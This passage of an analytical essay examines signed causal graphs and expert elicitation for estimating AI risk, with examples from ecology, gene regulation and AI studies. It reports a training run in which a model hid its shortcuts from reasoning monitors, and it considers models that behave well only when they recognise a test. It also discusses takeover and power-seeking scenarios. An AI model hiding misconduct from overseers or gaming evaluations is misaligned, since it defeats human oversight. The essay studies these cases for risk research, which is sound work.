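McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. For the other risks, McAleese used estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Nuclear war, climate change, natural disasters and similar dangers together came to about 0.003 percent a year. New technologies other than AI came to about 8 percent over the century, or roughly 0.08 percent a year if spread evenly. On these figures, a year's delay reduces the total risk. It would still do so if safety research were ten times less productive,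 but would increase the total risk if research were a hundred times less productive.

The even spread is a weak assumption because a new technology may bring most of its danger soon after it becomes widely available. McAleese's source puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 this century. If most of that risk fell in the year of the delay, the risk in that year would exceed the break-even value of 1.96 percent. Delay may also increase AI risk itself. McAleese notes that cheaper computer hardware would let more organisations build superintelligence, including some with no safety team. The reduction in AI risk used in the formula must be net of such effects.

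More recent figures for the benefit of delay are much larger. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* supposes "for the sake of example" that a full-speed transition from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. In the same example, regulation based on risk assessments lowers that chance to about 40 percent. The organisation says it is highly uncertain about how fast the transition would be and how hard it is to make AI safe.

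Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built a model around these numbers, treating the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of the transition. The fall from 75 to 40 percent is therefore an input to the model, and we cannot count it as independent evidence. The model's contribution is to show how the value of a pause changes over time. The cost of waiting is the danger from AI systems already in use, and the model leaves out pandemics, wars and other dangers. Another month's pause lowers the risk if

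m × A > w,

where m is the rate at which research reduces all later danger, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the current AI for another month.

At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235, so a pause removes about fifty times as much danger as it adds. If the full-speed risk is 75 percent, a pause then would lower the risk as long as a month of research removed more than about 0.2 percent of later danger. Gan's fitted value is 8.3 percent, so we can be very unsure how productive safety research is and still know that the pause lowers risk. Later in the transition, the current AI is more dangerous and there is less danger left to prevent. From about month 15.9, a pause with the usual amount of safety research raises the risk, so a single sign on an arrow from "delay" to "catastrophe" could not be correct for both the start and this later period.

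The answer also depends on which outcome people care about. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves the effects on future generations to later work. It counts ordinary deaths as a harm of waiting, since a safe superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. In its model, people have about 40 years left to live on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise that to 1,400. Without one, roughly 2.5 percent of people die each year, far more than McAleese's estimate of the other existential risks.

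With these life expectancies and an initial AI risk of 50 percent, a year's delay has to cut the risk by about 1.2 percentage points to increase the expected length of people's lives. McAleese's one point a year is too little for that, although it easily justified a delay when the goal was to avoid existential catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's illustrative fall of 35 points would justify a year's delay under either goal.

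## Predicted signs tested against ecosystems and AI systems

The calculations so far have taken the signs on the arrows as given. Nobody can check those signs against AI catastrophe, because it has never happened. Ecologists and cell biologists also draw signed causal graphs, and they can compare the predicted signs with detailed simulations or measurements. Acyclic graphs are of little use to them because their systems are full of feedback. For example, predators reduce the prey they live on. AI risk has feedback too, but the AI Transition Model's rules exclude it.

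### Loop analysis

In 1974, the biologist Richard Levins published loop analysis, a method for graphs with feedback. Justus (2006) explains in *Loop analysis and qualitative modeling* that the method can predict how a system at balance responds to a lasting change in the growth rate of one factor, such as when a lake receives a constant extra supply of a nutrient. The method gives the direction in which each factor has moved once the system reaches a new balance.

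An invented pond contains algae, shrimp that eat the algae, and fish that eat both. The algae shade one another and so limit their own growth, but the shrimp and fish are limited only by food and predators. If someone starts adding fertiliser, which feeds the algae, the pond ends up with fewer shrimp, even though the arrow from algae to shrimp is positive.

This happens because the fish population holds steady only when each fish finds just enough food to replace itself. With more algae to eat, the fish keep multiplying until shrimp are scarce enough to cancel the gain. The next table gives invented numbers for how one extra unit of each species changes the growth rates.

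| Growth rate of | One more unit of algae | One more unit of shrimp | One more unit of fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algae | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Shrimp | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Fish | +0.5 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose the fertiliser adds 3 to the growth rate of the algae. At the new balance, algae are up by 2 units, shrimp are down by 1 and fish are up by 2. The shrimp gain 2 from the extra algae and lose 2 to the extra fish. The fish gain 1 from the extra algae and lose 1 from the drop in shrimp. The algae gain 3 from the fertiliser and 1 from the drop in shrimp, and lose 2 to crowding and 2 to the extra fish.

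Levins's rule gives the direction without the numbers. For each path from the pushed factor to the factor of interest, we multiply the signs along the path as before. Then we look at the factors that are not on the path and ask what feedback they have among themselves:

- If it is negative, so that they correct a disturbance, the path keeps its sign.
- If there is none, the path contributes nothing.
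- If it is positive, so that they amplify a disturbance, the path's sign reverses.

A path that includes every factor keeps its sign. In the pond, the direct path from algae to shrimp leaves out the fish, which do not limit their own numbers, so this path contributes nothing. The path from algae through fish to shrimp includes every factor, and its sign is + ⊗ − = −, so the net sign is negative for any strengths that give the pond a stable balance. In an acyclic graph where every factor settles down on its own, no path drops out or reverses sign, so the ordinary sign tables are a special case of this rule.

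Small changes to the graph can undo the result. Suppose the fish also compete for nesting sites, so that one more unit of fish lowers the growth rate of fish by *s*. The direct path from algae to shrimp then affects the prediction again, in the opposite direction to the path through the fish. With the other numbers unchanged, the shrimp decline if *s* is below 0.5 and increase if it is above. A short experiment would also give the opposite sign to a long one, because the shrimp increase in the first weeks, when the algae have responded to fertiliser but the fish have not yet bred.

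In the invented pond, feeding the fish increases the algae, even though fish eat algae, because the extra fish remove so many of the shrimp. *Relevance of community structure in assessing indeterminacy of ecological predictions* (Dambacher, Li and Rossignol, 2002) traces a push on the top predator through a three-species system with omnivory. The push might be extra food or an inherited advantage such as sharper claws.

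Feedback can also weaken an intervention's effect without reversing it. *Indirect Effects in Ecological Interaction Networks* (Higashi and Nakajima, 1995) describes a hypothetical farmer who kills a crop pest that has a predator and a competitor. With fewer pests, the predator declines and the crop grows, and both changes help the pest recover. The paper adds that a slight change in which species eat or compete with one another could make the same measure increase the pest population.

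Justus considers the method rigorous but narrow. It applies only to a system at a balance point, and the push must lead to a new stable balance. It covers only infinitesimally small pushes, because a larger one, such as a drought, can change the strengths of the interactions. Most systems that scientists study are not linear enough for the result to hold for larger pushes. AI fits these conditions poorly, because capabilities keep rising and there is no obvious balance to return to. The AI Safety Camp model of a pause in AI development, which also contains feedback loops, avoids the problem by simulating changes over time, but the simulation requires numbers.

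### Ambiguity in larger food webs

The pond example is unusual because it has a definite answer. In 1988 the ecologist Yodzis assigned random strengths to the interactions in food webs and calculated how each species would respond to a disturbance to another. Iles and Novak (2016) recount in *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs* that this and later studies showed that even moderate variation or error in the strengths can routinely reverse a species' response.

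In *Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems*, Dambacher, Li and Rossignol (2003) asked whether the graph alone shows which predictions are fragile. In loop analysis, an effect is a sum of contributions, each combining a path with loops among the factors off that path. They calculated a weight for each effect by taking the difference between the numbers of positive and negative contributions and dividing it by the total number. In a five-factor graph of a plankton community, for example, one effect has six positive contributions and one negative, so its weight is 5/7, or 0.71. The weight is 1 when all contributions have the same sign and 0 when there are as many positive as negative ones.

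They tested this measure on 18 graphs with five or ten factors, some from published ecosystems and some constructed for the test. For each graph they drew 5,000 sets of interaction strengths at random between 0.01 and 1, discarded those without a stable balance, and compared the sign of each calculated response with the sign predicted from the count. They did this once with each factor's self-limitation fixed at full strength and once with it random. When the weight was above 0.5, meaning that contributions of one sign outnumbered those of the other by more than three to one, the predicted sign was generally right more than 90 percent of the time. Below 0.5, the success rate dropped quickly.

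The plankton graph has 25 possible effects, counting each factor's effect on itself. Eight have a weight of 1, five have a weight of 0, and twelve lie in between. With one plausible set of strengths, the predicted sign was right for all 17 effects with a weight of at least 0.5 and wrong for the other eight. Five of those eight were ties, which Dambacher and colleagues score as predictions of no change. Ties are almost always scored as wrong, because a calculation with actual numbers almost never gives exactly zero. The other three predictions had the wrong direction.

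This method counts contributions, much as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen counted arrows to set research priorities. Counting works well here because every strength comes from the same random distribution, so no contribution is likely to be systematically much larger than the rest. But if an ecologist knows that the one negative contribution runs through the strongest interaction in the lake, a count of six positive to one negative is weak evidence that the overall effect is positive. Dambacher and colleagues accept that replacing the details of each contribution with a count is "an enormous loss of information", and prefer to examine the details where the graph is small enough.

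Dambacher and colleagues also applied the measure to the food web of Narragansett Bay, which Yodzis had studied. All effects in that web had weights below 0.31, and the average was 0.10. In a web from an abandoned field, only 4 of 36 effects had a weight above zero, and each of those weights was 0.10. The ambiguity in these two webs was therefore expected from their structure. Dambacher and colleagues stress that such ambiguity need not be typical of all ecosystems, and their 18 graphs ranged from highly predictable to barely predictable.

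Results for larger webs are less encouraging. In *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011) took the structure of 17 well-studied food webs, gave the interactions hypothetical strengths, and calculated how every species would respond to a push on every other. They then tried to predict the directions of those responses from the signs of the interactions alone. A supplement, *Calculating the weighted-predictions matrix of loop analysis* (Novak 2011), lists the results. The table shows six of the webs, after merging species that have the same predators and prey.

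| Food web | Species or groups | Links between them | Directions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canton Creek | 102 | 696 | 60% |
| Chesapeake Bay | 31 | 67 | 56% |
| Scotch Broom | 85 | 219 | 55% |
| Bridge Brook Lake | 25 | 104 | 51% |
| Grassland | 61 | 97 | 50% |
| Skipwith Pond | 25 | 189 | 50% |

Canton Creek had the best result of the 17 webs, and ten were at 50 percent, which is what a coin toss would get. Size alone does not explain the differences, since the largest web in the table did best and one of the smallest did worst.

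Novak and colleagues conclude that predictions quickly become too ambiguous to rely on once a food web has about 25 pairwise interactions, unless the strengths of those interactions are estimated very well. The 25 arrows in the AI Transition Model are not comparable to those 25 interactions. A single feeding relationship contains two arrows, one in each direction, and so forms a loop, whereas the AI graph has no loops.

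Even poor estimates of strength gave better predictions on average than signs alone. According to Novak, accurate values for the weakest interactions hardly helped when the others were uncertain, but accurate values for the strongest ones slowed the loss of accuracy. This suggests that someone with time to measure only a few arrows in a tangled graph should start with those that seem strongest. The earlier advice to look for a weak arrow in each harmful path still suits a policy with only one or two such paths.

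Iles and Novak later found that among food webs of similar size, those with more connections were easier to predict. They simulated 5,000 webs that started with 10 to 60 species, and derived the interaction strengths from body size instead of drawing them from one fixed distribution. The more connected webs were more predictable because they had many very weak interactions and a few strong ones, which largely determined the outcome. Larger webs were still harder to predict than smaller ones. A signed graph of AI risk might also be more predictable than it looks if a few arrows dominate. Ecologists can use body size to work out which interactions are strong, but nobody has a similar rule for AI.

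These success rates all come from comparing predictions with other calculations, not with real ecosystems. They therefore measure how much information is lost by using only signs when the graph is correct, but not the errors that come from a wrong graph. Tests on real ecosystems are rare because they take a lot of work. To measure every interaction among ten species, ecologists would have to perturb each species in turn, wait for the ecosystem to settle, and record all ten responses. Dambacher and colleagues found only two published studies that had measured every interaction this way in natural systems, one in an abandoned field and one on a university lawn.

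Some signed models have been checked against observations of ecosystems. Models that treat a food web as a single chain, from plants to grazers to predators, have predicted individual ecosystems poorly. In 2000, Hulot and colleagues used loop analysis to refute such models, with graphs that had several kinds of organism at each feeding level. In 1999, Dambacher and others used a signed graph to explain a long record of published results on snowshoe hares, their food and their predators. The hare study is weaker evidence for the method, because a modeller explaining known results can keep adjusting the graph until it fits. The study did suggest an experiment that could rule out some of the competing graphs.

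### Signed graphs of gene regulation

Cell biologists can measure thousands of responses in one experiment. Chindelevitch, Loh and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing statistical significance in causal graphs*, used a signed graph of about 250,000 relationships drawn largely from published research. An arrow shows, for example, that raising the activity of one gene raises or lowers that of another. They compared the graph's predictions with measurements from an earlier experiment by other researchers, who treated mouse cartilage cells with the drug dexamethasone and recorded which genes became more or less active.

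The method is meant to find the cause of a set of changes. For each possible cause in the graph, a computer lists the genes that the cause should raise or lower and compares them with the measurements. A prediction counts as right if the gene changed in the predicted direction, wrong if it changed in the opposite direction, and neither if it showed no statistically significant change. In this example the predictions covered only genes one arrow away from the cause. For longer distances the method takes the sign of the shortest path, so it never returns a "?".

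The researchers knew which drug the cells had received, so that drug's row in the results can be used to test the graph's signs. The graph had the right sign for 20 genes and the wrong one for 4. Randomly shuffling the measured changes among the genes would produce agreement this good only about six times in a million, so the signs do contain information.

The result also overstates how well the graph predicts, because the score does not fall when a gene that should have risen does not change. For anyone planning an intervention, that is a failed prediction. Good agreement also does not identify the cause. A general response to low oxygen scored highest, with 48 signs right and 9 wrong, although nobody had reduced the oxygen. Chindelevitch and colleagues regard this as a plausible clue to how cartilage cells develop, since these cells live without a blood supply. Another candidate, the gene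 NRF2, had 9 signs right and 4 wrong, which was not statistically significant, and other research suggests that it affects cartilage cells in the opposite way to the drug.

The four wrong signs matter for AI risk because the arrows came from the literature, and the experiment tested them in one particular kind of cell. Some of the errors may be noise in the measurements. But if about one sign in six fails when people carry it over to a new setting, long chains become unreliable even without any conflict between paths. A chain gives the right direction only if an even number of its arrows are wrong. If each arrow is right with probability 5/6, independently of the others, a chain of n arrows is right with probability

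½ + ½ × (2/3)ⁿ.

| Arrows in the chain | Chance that the chain's sign is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 57% |

Nobody knows the corresponding error rate for arrows about AI. There is no obvious reason to expect it to be lower than in cell biology, where researchers have tested many of the arrows in the laboratory.

### Experiments on single arrows in AI

Researchers cannot run trials of an AI catastrophe, but they can test some of the causal arrows that might lead to one. The plus or minus sign on an arrow has to hold for every combination of the effect's other direct causes, and ten other yes/no causes have 1,024 combinations. An experiment covers one of these or averages over a few. If the average effect is clearly opposite to the sign, the sign is wrong, because effects that all point one way cannot average out to the other. But the effect may still reverse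 in untested conditions even when the average agrees with the sign.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run relevant to the arrow from punishing bad behaviour to the behaviour itself. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to look for misconduct. In this run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

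A modeller who read only the written reasoning would have concluded that the penalty worked. The graph needs at least two arrows from the penalty, a negative one to open shortcuts and a positive one to hidden shortcuts. Whether the total rose or fell depends on what the percentages are shares of. If they are shares of all shortcuts, hidden ones rose by about 77 percent but the total fell by about 45 percent. If they are shares of all tasks, with at most one shortcut per task, the total rose if open shortcuts had occurred in fewer than about 41 percent of tasks. Even if the total fell, the model could be more dangerous, because the people monitoring it could no longer see many of the remaining shortcuts.

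This single training run refutes the claim that penalising written reasoning never increases hidden misconduct, but it does not show that the penalty always does so. The result could depend on the model, the tasks and the size of the penalty. A penalty based on the finished work might have a different effect, since a model could not avoid it by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and this precaution is sensible even if the sign of the effect varies between conditions.

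Many people fear that AI capabilities could lead to human-caused catastrophe by helping amateurs make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested an early step on that path, whether help from AI makes novices better at laboratory work. The trial had 153 participants in a real laboratory and assigned the help at random. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

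This result does not justify putting a zero on the arrow, because a trial of this size can miss effects that matter. For example, if the two groups were equal in size and AI raised the share of novices who finished from 10 to 15 percent (invented rates), the trial would fail to find a significant difference about six times out of seven. The result doesn't count against a plus either, because a plus is compatible with no effect.

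The trial tested only novices using mid-2025 models. AI models have become much more capable since then, so help that made no difference in the trial could make one now. People with laboratory training might also benefit where novices do not, because novices may be unable to carry out even good advice. A trial with only novices cannot detect this synergy between AI help and skill. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. A modeller could record this as a context-specific sign, with the context including the date of the models.

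*Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), tests the arrow from alignment training to misbehaviour. In the AI Transition Model, alignment research's benefit depends on this kind of work lowering misalignment potential. The experiments compared several ways of training older Claude models. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why.

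Training directly on cases like those in the test, by contrast, improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. If a developer judged the training by the test alone, the path from training through a better score to safer behaviour would look positive, much as drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats once looked like a way to prevent deaths.

"Alignment training" is therefore too broad to be a single node with a single sign, just as "more AI governance" was. The model could instead have separate nodes for each training method, the test score, and behaviour in other situations. The advice training would have a negative effect on misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas, and the direct training would have a positive effect on the test score but no established effect on the audits. These signs would hold for the older models in the experiments. A newer model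 might recognise more of the tests as tests and behave well only on those, so the developer would have to repeat the comparison before relying on these signs.

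## Asking experts for signs and for numbers

Most arrows in a graph of AI risk have not been tested by experiment, so modellers have to rely on what experts believe. An expert can give a sign, a word such as "likely", or a probability. Signs take much less work than probabilities. A yes/no factor with six yes/no causes needs six signs but 64 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. There is also evidence that experts agree more about signs than about numbers.

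### Pig experts in six countries

*Probability Assessments from Multiple Experts* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2010), the best study of this, describes a Bayesian network that helps vets detect classical swine fever, an infectious viral disease. The network had 32 factors and more than 1,100 probabilities, all from one Dutch expert. To find out whether experts elsewhere would agree, the researchers asked 38 pig experts in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Britain, Italy and Poland to estimate some of the same probabilities by marking a printed scale.

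| Symptom | Condition of the pig | Dutch expert | Lowest and highest of the others | Average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tear marks | Early swine fever only | 0.29 | 0.15–0.95 | 0.58 |
| Tear marks | Also a gut infection | 0.29 | 0.15–0.85 | 0.56 |
| Tear marks | Also a respiratory infection | 0.66 | 0.10–1.00 | 0.67 |
| Tear marks | Also both infections | 0.66 | 0.20–1.00 | 0.72 |
| Snivelling | Healthy upper airways | 0.01 | 0.05–0.96 | 0.30 |
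| Snivelling | Infected upper airways | 0.20 | 0.26–1.00 | 0.74 |

The experts gave very different numbers. For snivelling, both of the Dutch expert's estimates are lower than every estimate from the other countries. But the experts mostly agreed on which probabilities should be higher. Of the 29 who gave numbers for both snivelling questions, 28 thought that a pig with infected airways was at least as likely to snivel as one without. For tear marks, 18 of 29 (62 percent) put all four probabilities in the order the researchers expected, which is the order in the table. A random ranking would match that order about 4 percent of the time. The questions came in a different order, so the experts couldn't have matched it just by giving a higher number each time.

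Van der Gaag and colleagues think the experts took their first number from memory and then adjusted it for each related question. Their experience varied, so they started from different numbers, but they knew which way to adjust. In six of the 11 series that broke the expected order, the expert had adjusted in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

One country's experts gave much lower estimates for tear marks than the other experts did. The researchers suspect that a poor translation led them to estimate the chance of *no* tear marks. But that country's averages rise in the expected order, from 0.21 for swine fever alone to 0.43 with both infections, and they should have fallen if all its experts had made this mistake. Another explanation is that the experts found the questions very hard because, as they pointed out, their country had no swine fever.

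Strength labels would have been less reliable than signs. The effect of infected airways on snivelling, calculated as the average estimate for infected airways minus the one for healthy airways, ranges from 0.31 to 0.59 across the six countries. The Dutch expert's figures give 0.19. With a cut-off of 0.30, the arrow would be labelled strong in all six countries but weak in the Netherlands.

This is good evidence that experts can get directions right when they disagree about sizes, but the directions were easy. The researchers chose directions they regarded as common knowledge, such as that infected airways make a pig more likely to snivel. The study doesn't show that experts would agree about a disputed sign, such as whether a slowdown in AI development makes a catastrophe less likely. The researchers also didn't ask the experts whether an effect has the same direction in all circumstances,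 which a sign in a qualitative probabilistic network requires.

### What people mean by "likely"

People can mean very different probabilities by the same words, which limits the use of words as a compromise between signs and numbers. In 1951 an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Kent described this in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

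Publishing definitions of probability words has a limited effect on how readers interpret them. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to give numerical probabilities for statements from a climate report that defined each probability word. Their numbers still differed widely and often fell outside the definitions.

The order of the words is more stable. Some of the pig experts circled a word beside the scale, such as "improbable" or "expected", instead of marking a point. The researchers couldn't convert these words to numbers, but they could check their order. Five experts circled words for both snivelling questions, and all five put them in the expected order. For tear marks, three of the five who circled words for both questions did. A modeller can therefore use words to rank one expert's beliefs, but not to compare that expert with another.

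### Turning one arrow into a number

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) put a number on the arrow from AI capabilities to successful cyberattacks for one step of an attack. Most of them work at SaferAI, which builds quantitative models of AI risk.

The two factors first need exact definitions. "AI capabilities" became the hardest task that an AI model can solve in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles ranked in difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. "Successful cyberattacks" became the probability that a criminal group already inside a large American company's systems develops and deploys working malware there. Professional forecasters had estimated this probability at 25 percent without AI. Even with these definitions, participants wanted to know how good the company's defences were,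 how long the criminals had, and whether the AI model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Two participants misunderstood the question, and the researchers dropped their answers.

The experts worked in two groups. For each puzzle they gave an estimate, discussed it within their group and then revised it. The table shows the revised estimates for the three easiest of the five puzzles. Two experts left partway through.

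| Expert | Group | 7-minute puzzle | 42-minute puzzle | 123-minute puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 28% | 45% | 40% |
| 2 | A | 29% | 41% | – |
| 3 | A | 28% | 35% | 32% |
| 4 | A | 28% | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | B | 25.5% | 27% | 30% |
| 6 | B | 30% | 28% | – |
| 7 | B | 25.5% | 28% | 30% |

All 19 estimates were above 25 percent, so the experts agreed that AI help makes success more likely. But for the 42-minute puzzle, the estimated increase ranged from 2 to 20 percentage points.

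We can use the sign to check the numbers. An AI model that can solve harder puzzles should help criminals at least as much as one that can solve only easier ones, so the numbers should not fall from left to right in any row, but they do in three of the seven. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2012), in *Experiences with Eliciting Probabilities from Multiple Experts*, recommend enforcing such constraints when building a network. A simple way is to average the two numbers that are out of order, which would give Expert 1 a value of 42.5 percent for both of the harder puzzles. But it is better to ask the expert for a reason first. Expert 1 considered the 123-minute puzzle more tedious than creative, and thought that an AI model that could solve the 42-minute one might be more useful for malware. If Expert 1 is right, the puzzles may be ranked wrongly, and averaging would hide the error.

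How much precision we need depends on the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 attacks a year reach the malware step, and that each attack that gets past this step causes €10 million of damage on average. A safeguard that would stop the AI model from helping criminals at all costs €10 million a year, including the inconvenience to honest users. Each percentage point that AI adds to the chance of success then causes €2 million of damage a year, so the safeguard is worth its cost if AI adds more than 5 points. The experts only need to judge whether the chance of success with AI is above 30 percent.

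For an AI model that can solve the 42-minute puzzle, everyone in Group A gave an estimate above 30 percent, and everyone in Group B gave one below. Group A thought that many criminal groups lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than isolated puzzles and that few criminals know how to use AI well. The discussions may have made each group look more certain than it should have been. Group B's revised estimates for this puzzle were within one percentage point of each other, which someone who had consulted only that group might have mistaken for precision.

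Before combining the estimates, analysts can test how well calibrated each expert is. If an expert is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the ranges they give with 80 percent confidence contain the true value. Analysts can check this with questions whose answers they already know, such as how many ransomware attacks the police recorded last year, and give more weight to experts who do well. Such tests don't guarantee good judgement about events without precedent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, widely reported failure.

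With equal weights, the average for the 42-minute puzzle is 35.6 percent, which favours the safeguard. Anyone reporting this result should add that the experts' estimates of the damage caused by AI help range from €4 million to €40 million a year, that the break-even value is €10 million, and that the answer depends on whether puzzles are good evidence of practical skill. Researchers could test this with a trial in which people attempt realistic attacks with and without AI.

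The same disagreement matters much less for more capable models. For an AI model that can solve the hardest puzzles, Murray and colleagues report an estimated chance of success between 40 and 65 percent. In our example, AI help then causes €30 million to €80 million of damage a year, so the safeguard is worth its cost throughout that range.

### MTAIR

The most ambitious attempt to turn a qualitative map of AI risk into numbers is the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which extended Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's 2019 diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes the map and the first software for adding probabilities to it. The project planned to collect estimates from experts and calculate, for example, how much a given safety strategy would help if computer hardware improved faster than expected. Most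 of the map's arrows could not have supported that calculation by themselves, because an arrow meant that information about one factor is relevant to the probability of another, and only some of the arrows were causal.

The project later produced a working numerical model, described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, but it covers a single argument instead of the whole map. The argument is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's case that AI systems could seek power against people's wishes and cause an existential catastrophe. It has six steps, and the model multiplies their probabilities. Users can enter their own values or those of researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2022. To evaluate a policy, users can change one of the six probabilities, but they have to decide by how much.

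The median of the reviewers' results is a 9.15 percent chance of catastrophe. The model also fits a curve to the spread of their answers, which implies that half of experts would put the risk below 1 percent and a tenth would put it above 15 percent. One likely reason the two medians differ is that the curve treats the answers to the six questions as unrelated, although a reviewer who is pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about others.

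Multiplying uncertain numbers also lowers the median. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each with a probability of 0.5. The risk is 0.25. Now suppose each probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the other. The product is then 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 or 0.81, with equal chances. The median has dropped to 0.09, but the mean is still 0.25. Similarly, as the uncertainty about each step in Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 percent grows, the median falls to about 0.75 percent and the mean hardly changes. If we instead list the things that must all go right to avoid a catastrophe, greater uncertainty raises the median risk. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* concludes that neither shift is a reason to feel safer or less safe, and that decisions should depend on the mean.

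Experts had as much trouble with the definitions as with the numbers. A few reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's six steps at all, so the model has no result for those reviewers. Participants in a later workshop found "advanced capabilities" too vague and wanted to replace it with measurable skills such as hacking or producing propaganda. They also thought that a trillion dollars of damage, one of the model's intermediate steps, did not fit scenarios in which an AI gains power quietly or legally.

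### Extracting graphs from text

Building such models by hand is slow. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents AMTAIR, a program that tries to automate the work by using a language model to turn a written argument into a Bayesian network. According to the thesis chapter *AMTAIR*, the language model first extracts which claims influence which others, and then how likely the claims are and how strong the influences are. A person can check the structure between these steps. The program also checks that the graph has no loops and that the probabilities are consistent.

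A graph could pass both of these checks and still have arrows that are not causal or that point the wrong way. Carlsmith's report is also an unusually easy case because it gives a probability and detailed reasons for every premise, as another chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, points out. Most writing about AI risk has no such numbers, so someone or something would have to invent them. The program may be more useful for the first stage, since people could compare the graphs behind two conflicting essays before arguing about probabilities. Meyer also notes that when the extraction fails, it is often because the original text has an ambiguity that human readers had overlooked.

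### Language models as experts

SaferAI's pilot study covered one step of one attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extends the method to nine complete models of cyberattacks, from simple phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success, and the damage per attack.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated the effects of AI for only one of the nine models, which concerns ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. That model has ten uncertain factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion. The process can take weeks or months. To save time, the researchers didn't ask about steps that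 attackers already complete at least 85 percent of the time, because AI can hardly improve on those.

The experts agreed more on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers. An expert whose best guess is far from the others' should usually give a wider range to allow for being wrong, but the experts differed in how well they did this. The correlation between a guess's distance from the others and the width of its range was 0.8 for one expert, 0.08 for another, and 0.38 on average. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the value without AI, apparently without noticing that value.

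For the other eight models, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, where they could compare it with people, its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Such errors multiply, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70 percent too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were indeed much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large.

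The language model also got directions wrong more often than the human experts did. It sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less, even though it was told that this AI could also solve all the easier tasks. The experts' estimates implied that total risk rises steadily with AI capability. The researchers caution that the experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to give rising numbers.

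In two of the nine models, current AI appears to *reduce* the expected damage. Part of this may be an artefact of how the researchers turned ranges into averages. For quantities, they calculate the mean as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most likely number of attacks without AI is 100, with a range from 50 to 500. The mean is then 158. If the language model estimates 110 attacks with AI, with a range from 80 to 140, the mean is 110. The most likely number rises but the mean falls, only because the second range is narrower. Someone who took the arrow's sign from the means would make it negative, although the model's most likely numbers imply that it is positive.

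The other part of the explanation is that the language model predicted that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. If that prediction is right, the effect of AI on attacks does depend on the attacker's skill, and forcing every estimate to be positive would be a mistake.

The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They publish them so that other experts can see exactly where they disagree.

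### What counts as an estimate in the EU

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models may have to estimate risk whether or not good numbers exist. In the European Union, they can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code commits them to estimating the probability and severity of harm. They can give a quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. The chapter's examples include a rating such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high" impact, and a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros.

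A signed graph could contribute to the risk modelling that the code also requires, but it is not an estimate by itself because it contains neither a probability nor a severity. The code accepts one word for each, but the example of Kent's colleagues shows that two companies may mean very different probabilities when both write "unlikely". Companies must also justify why they consider a risk acceptable and include a safety margin for errors in the assessment.

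### False precision

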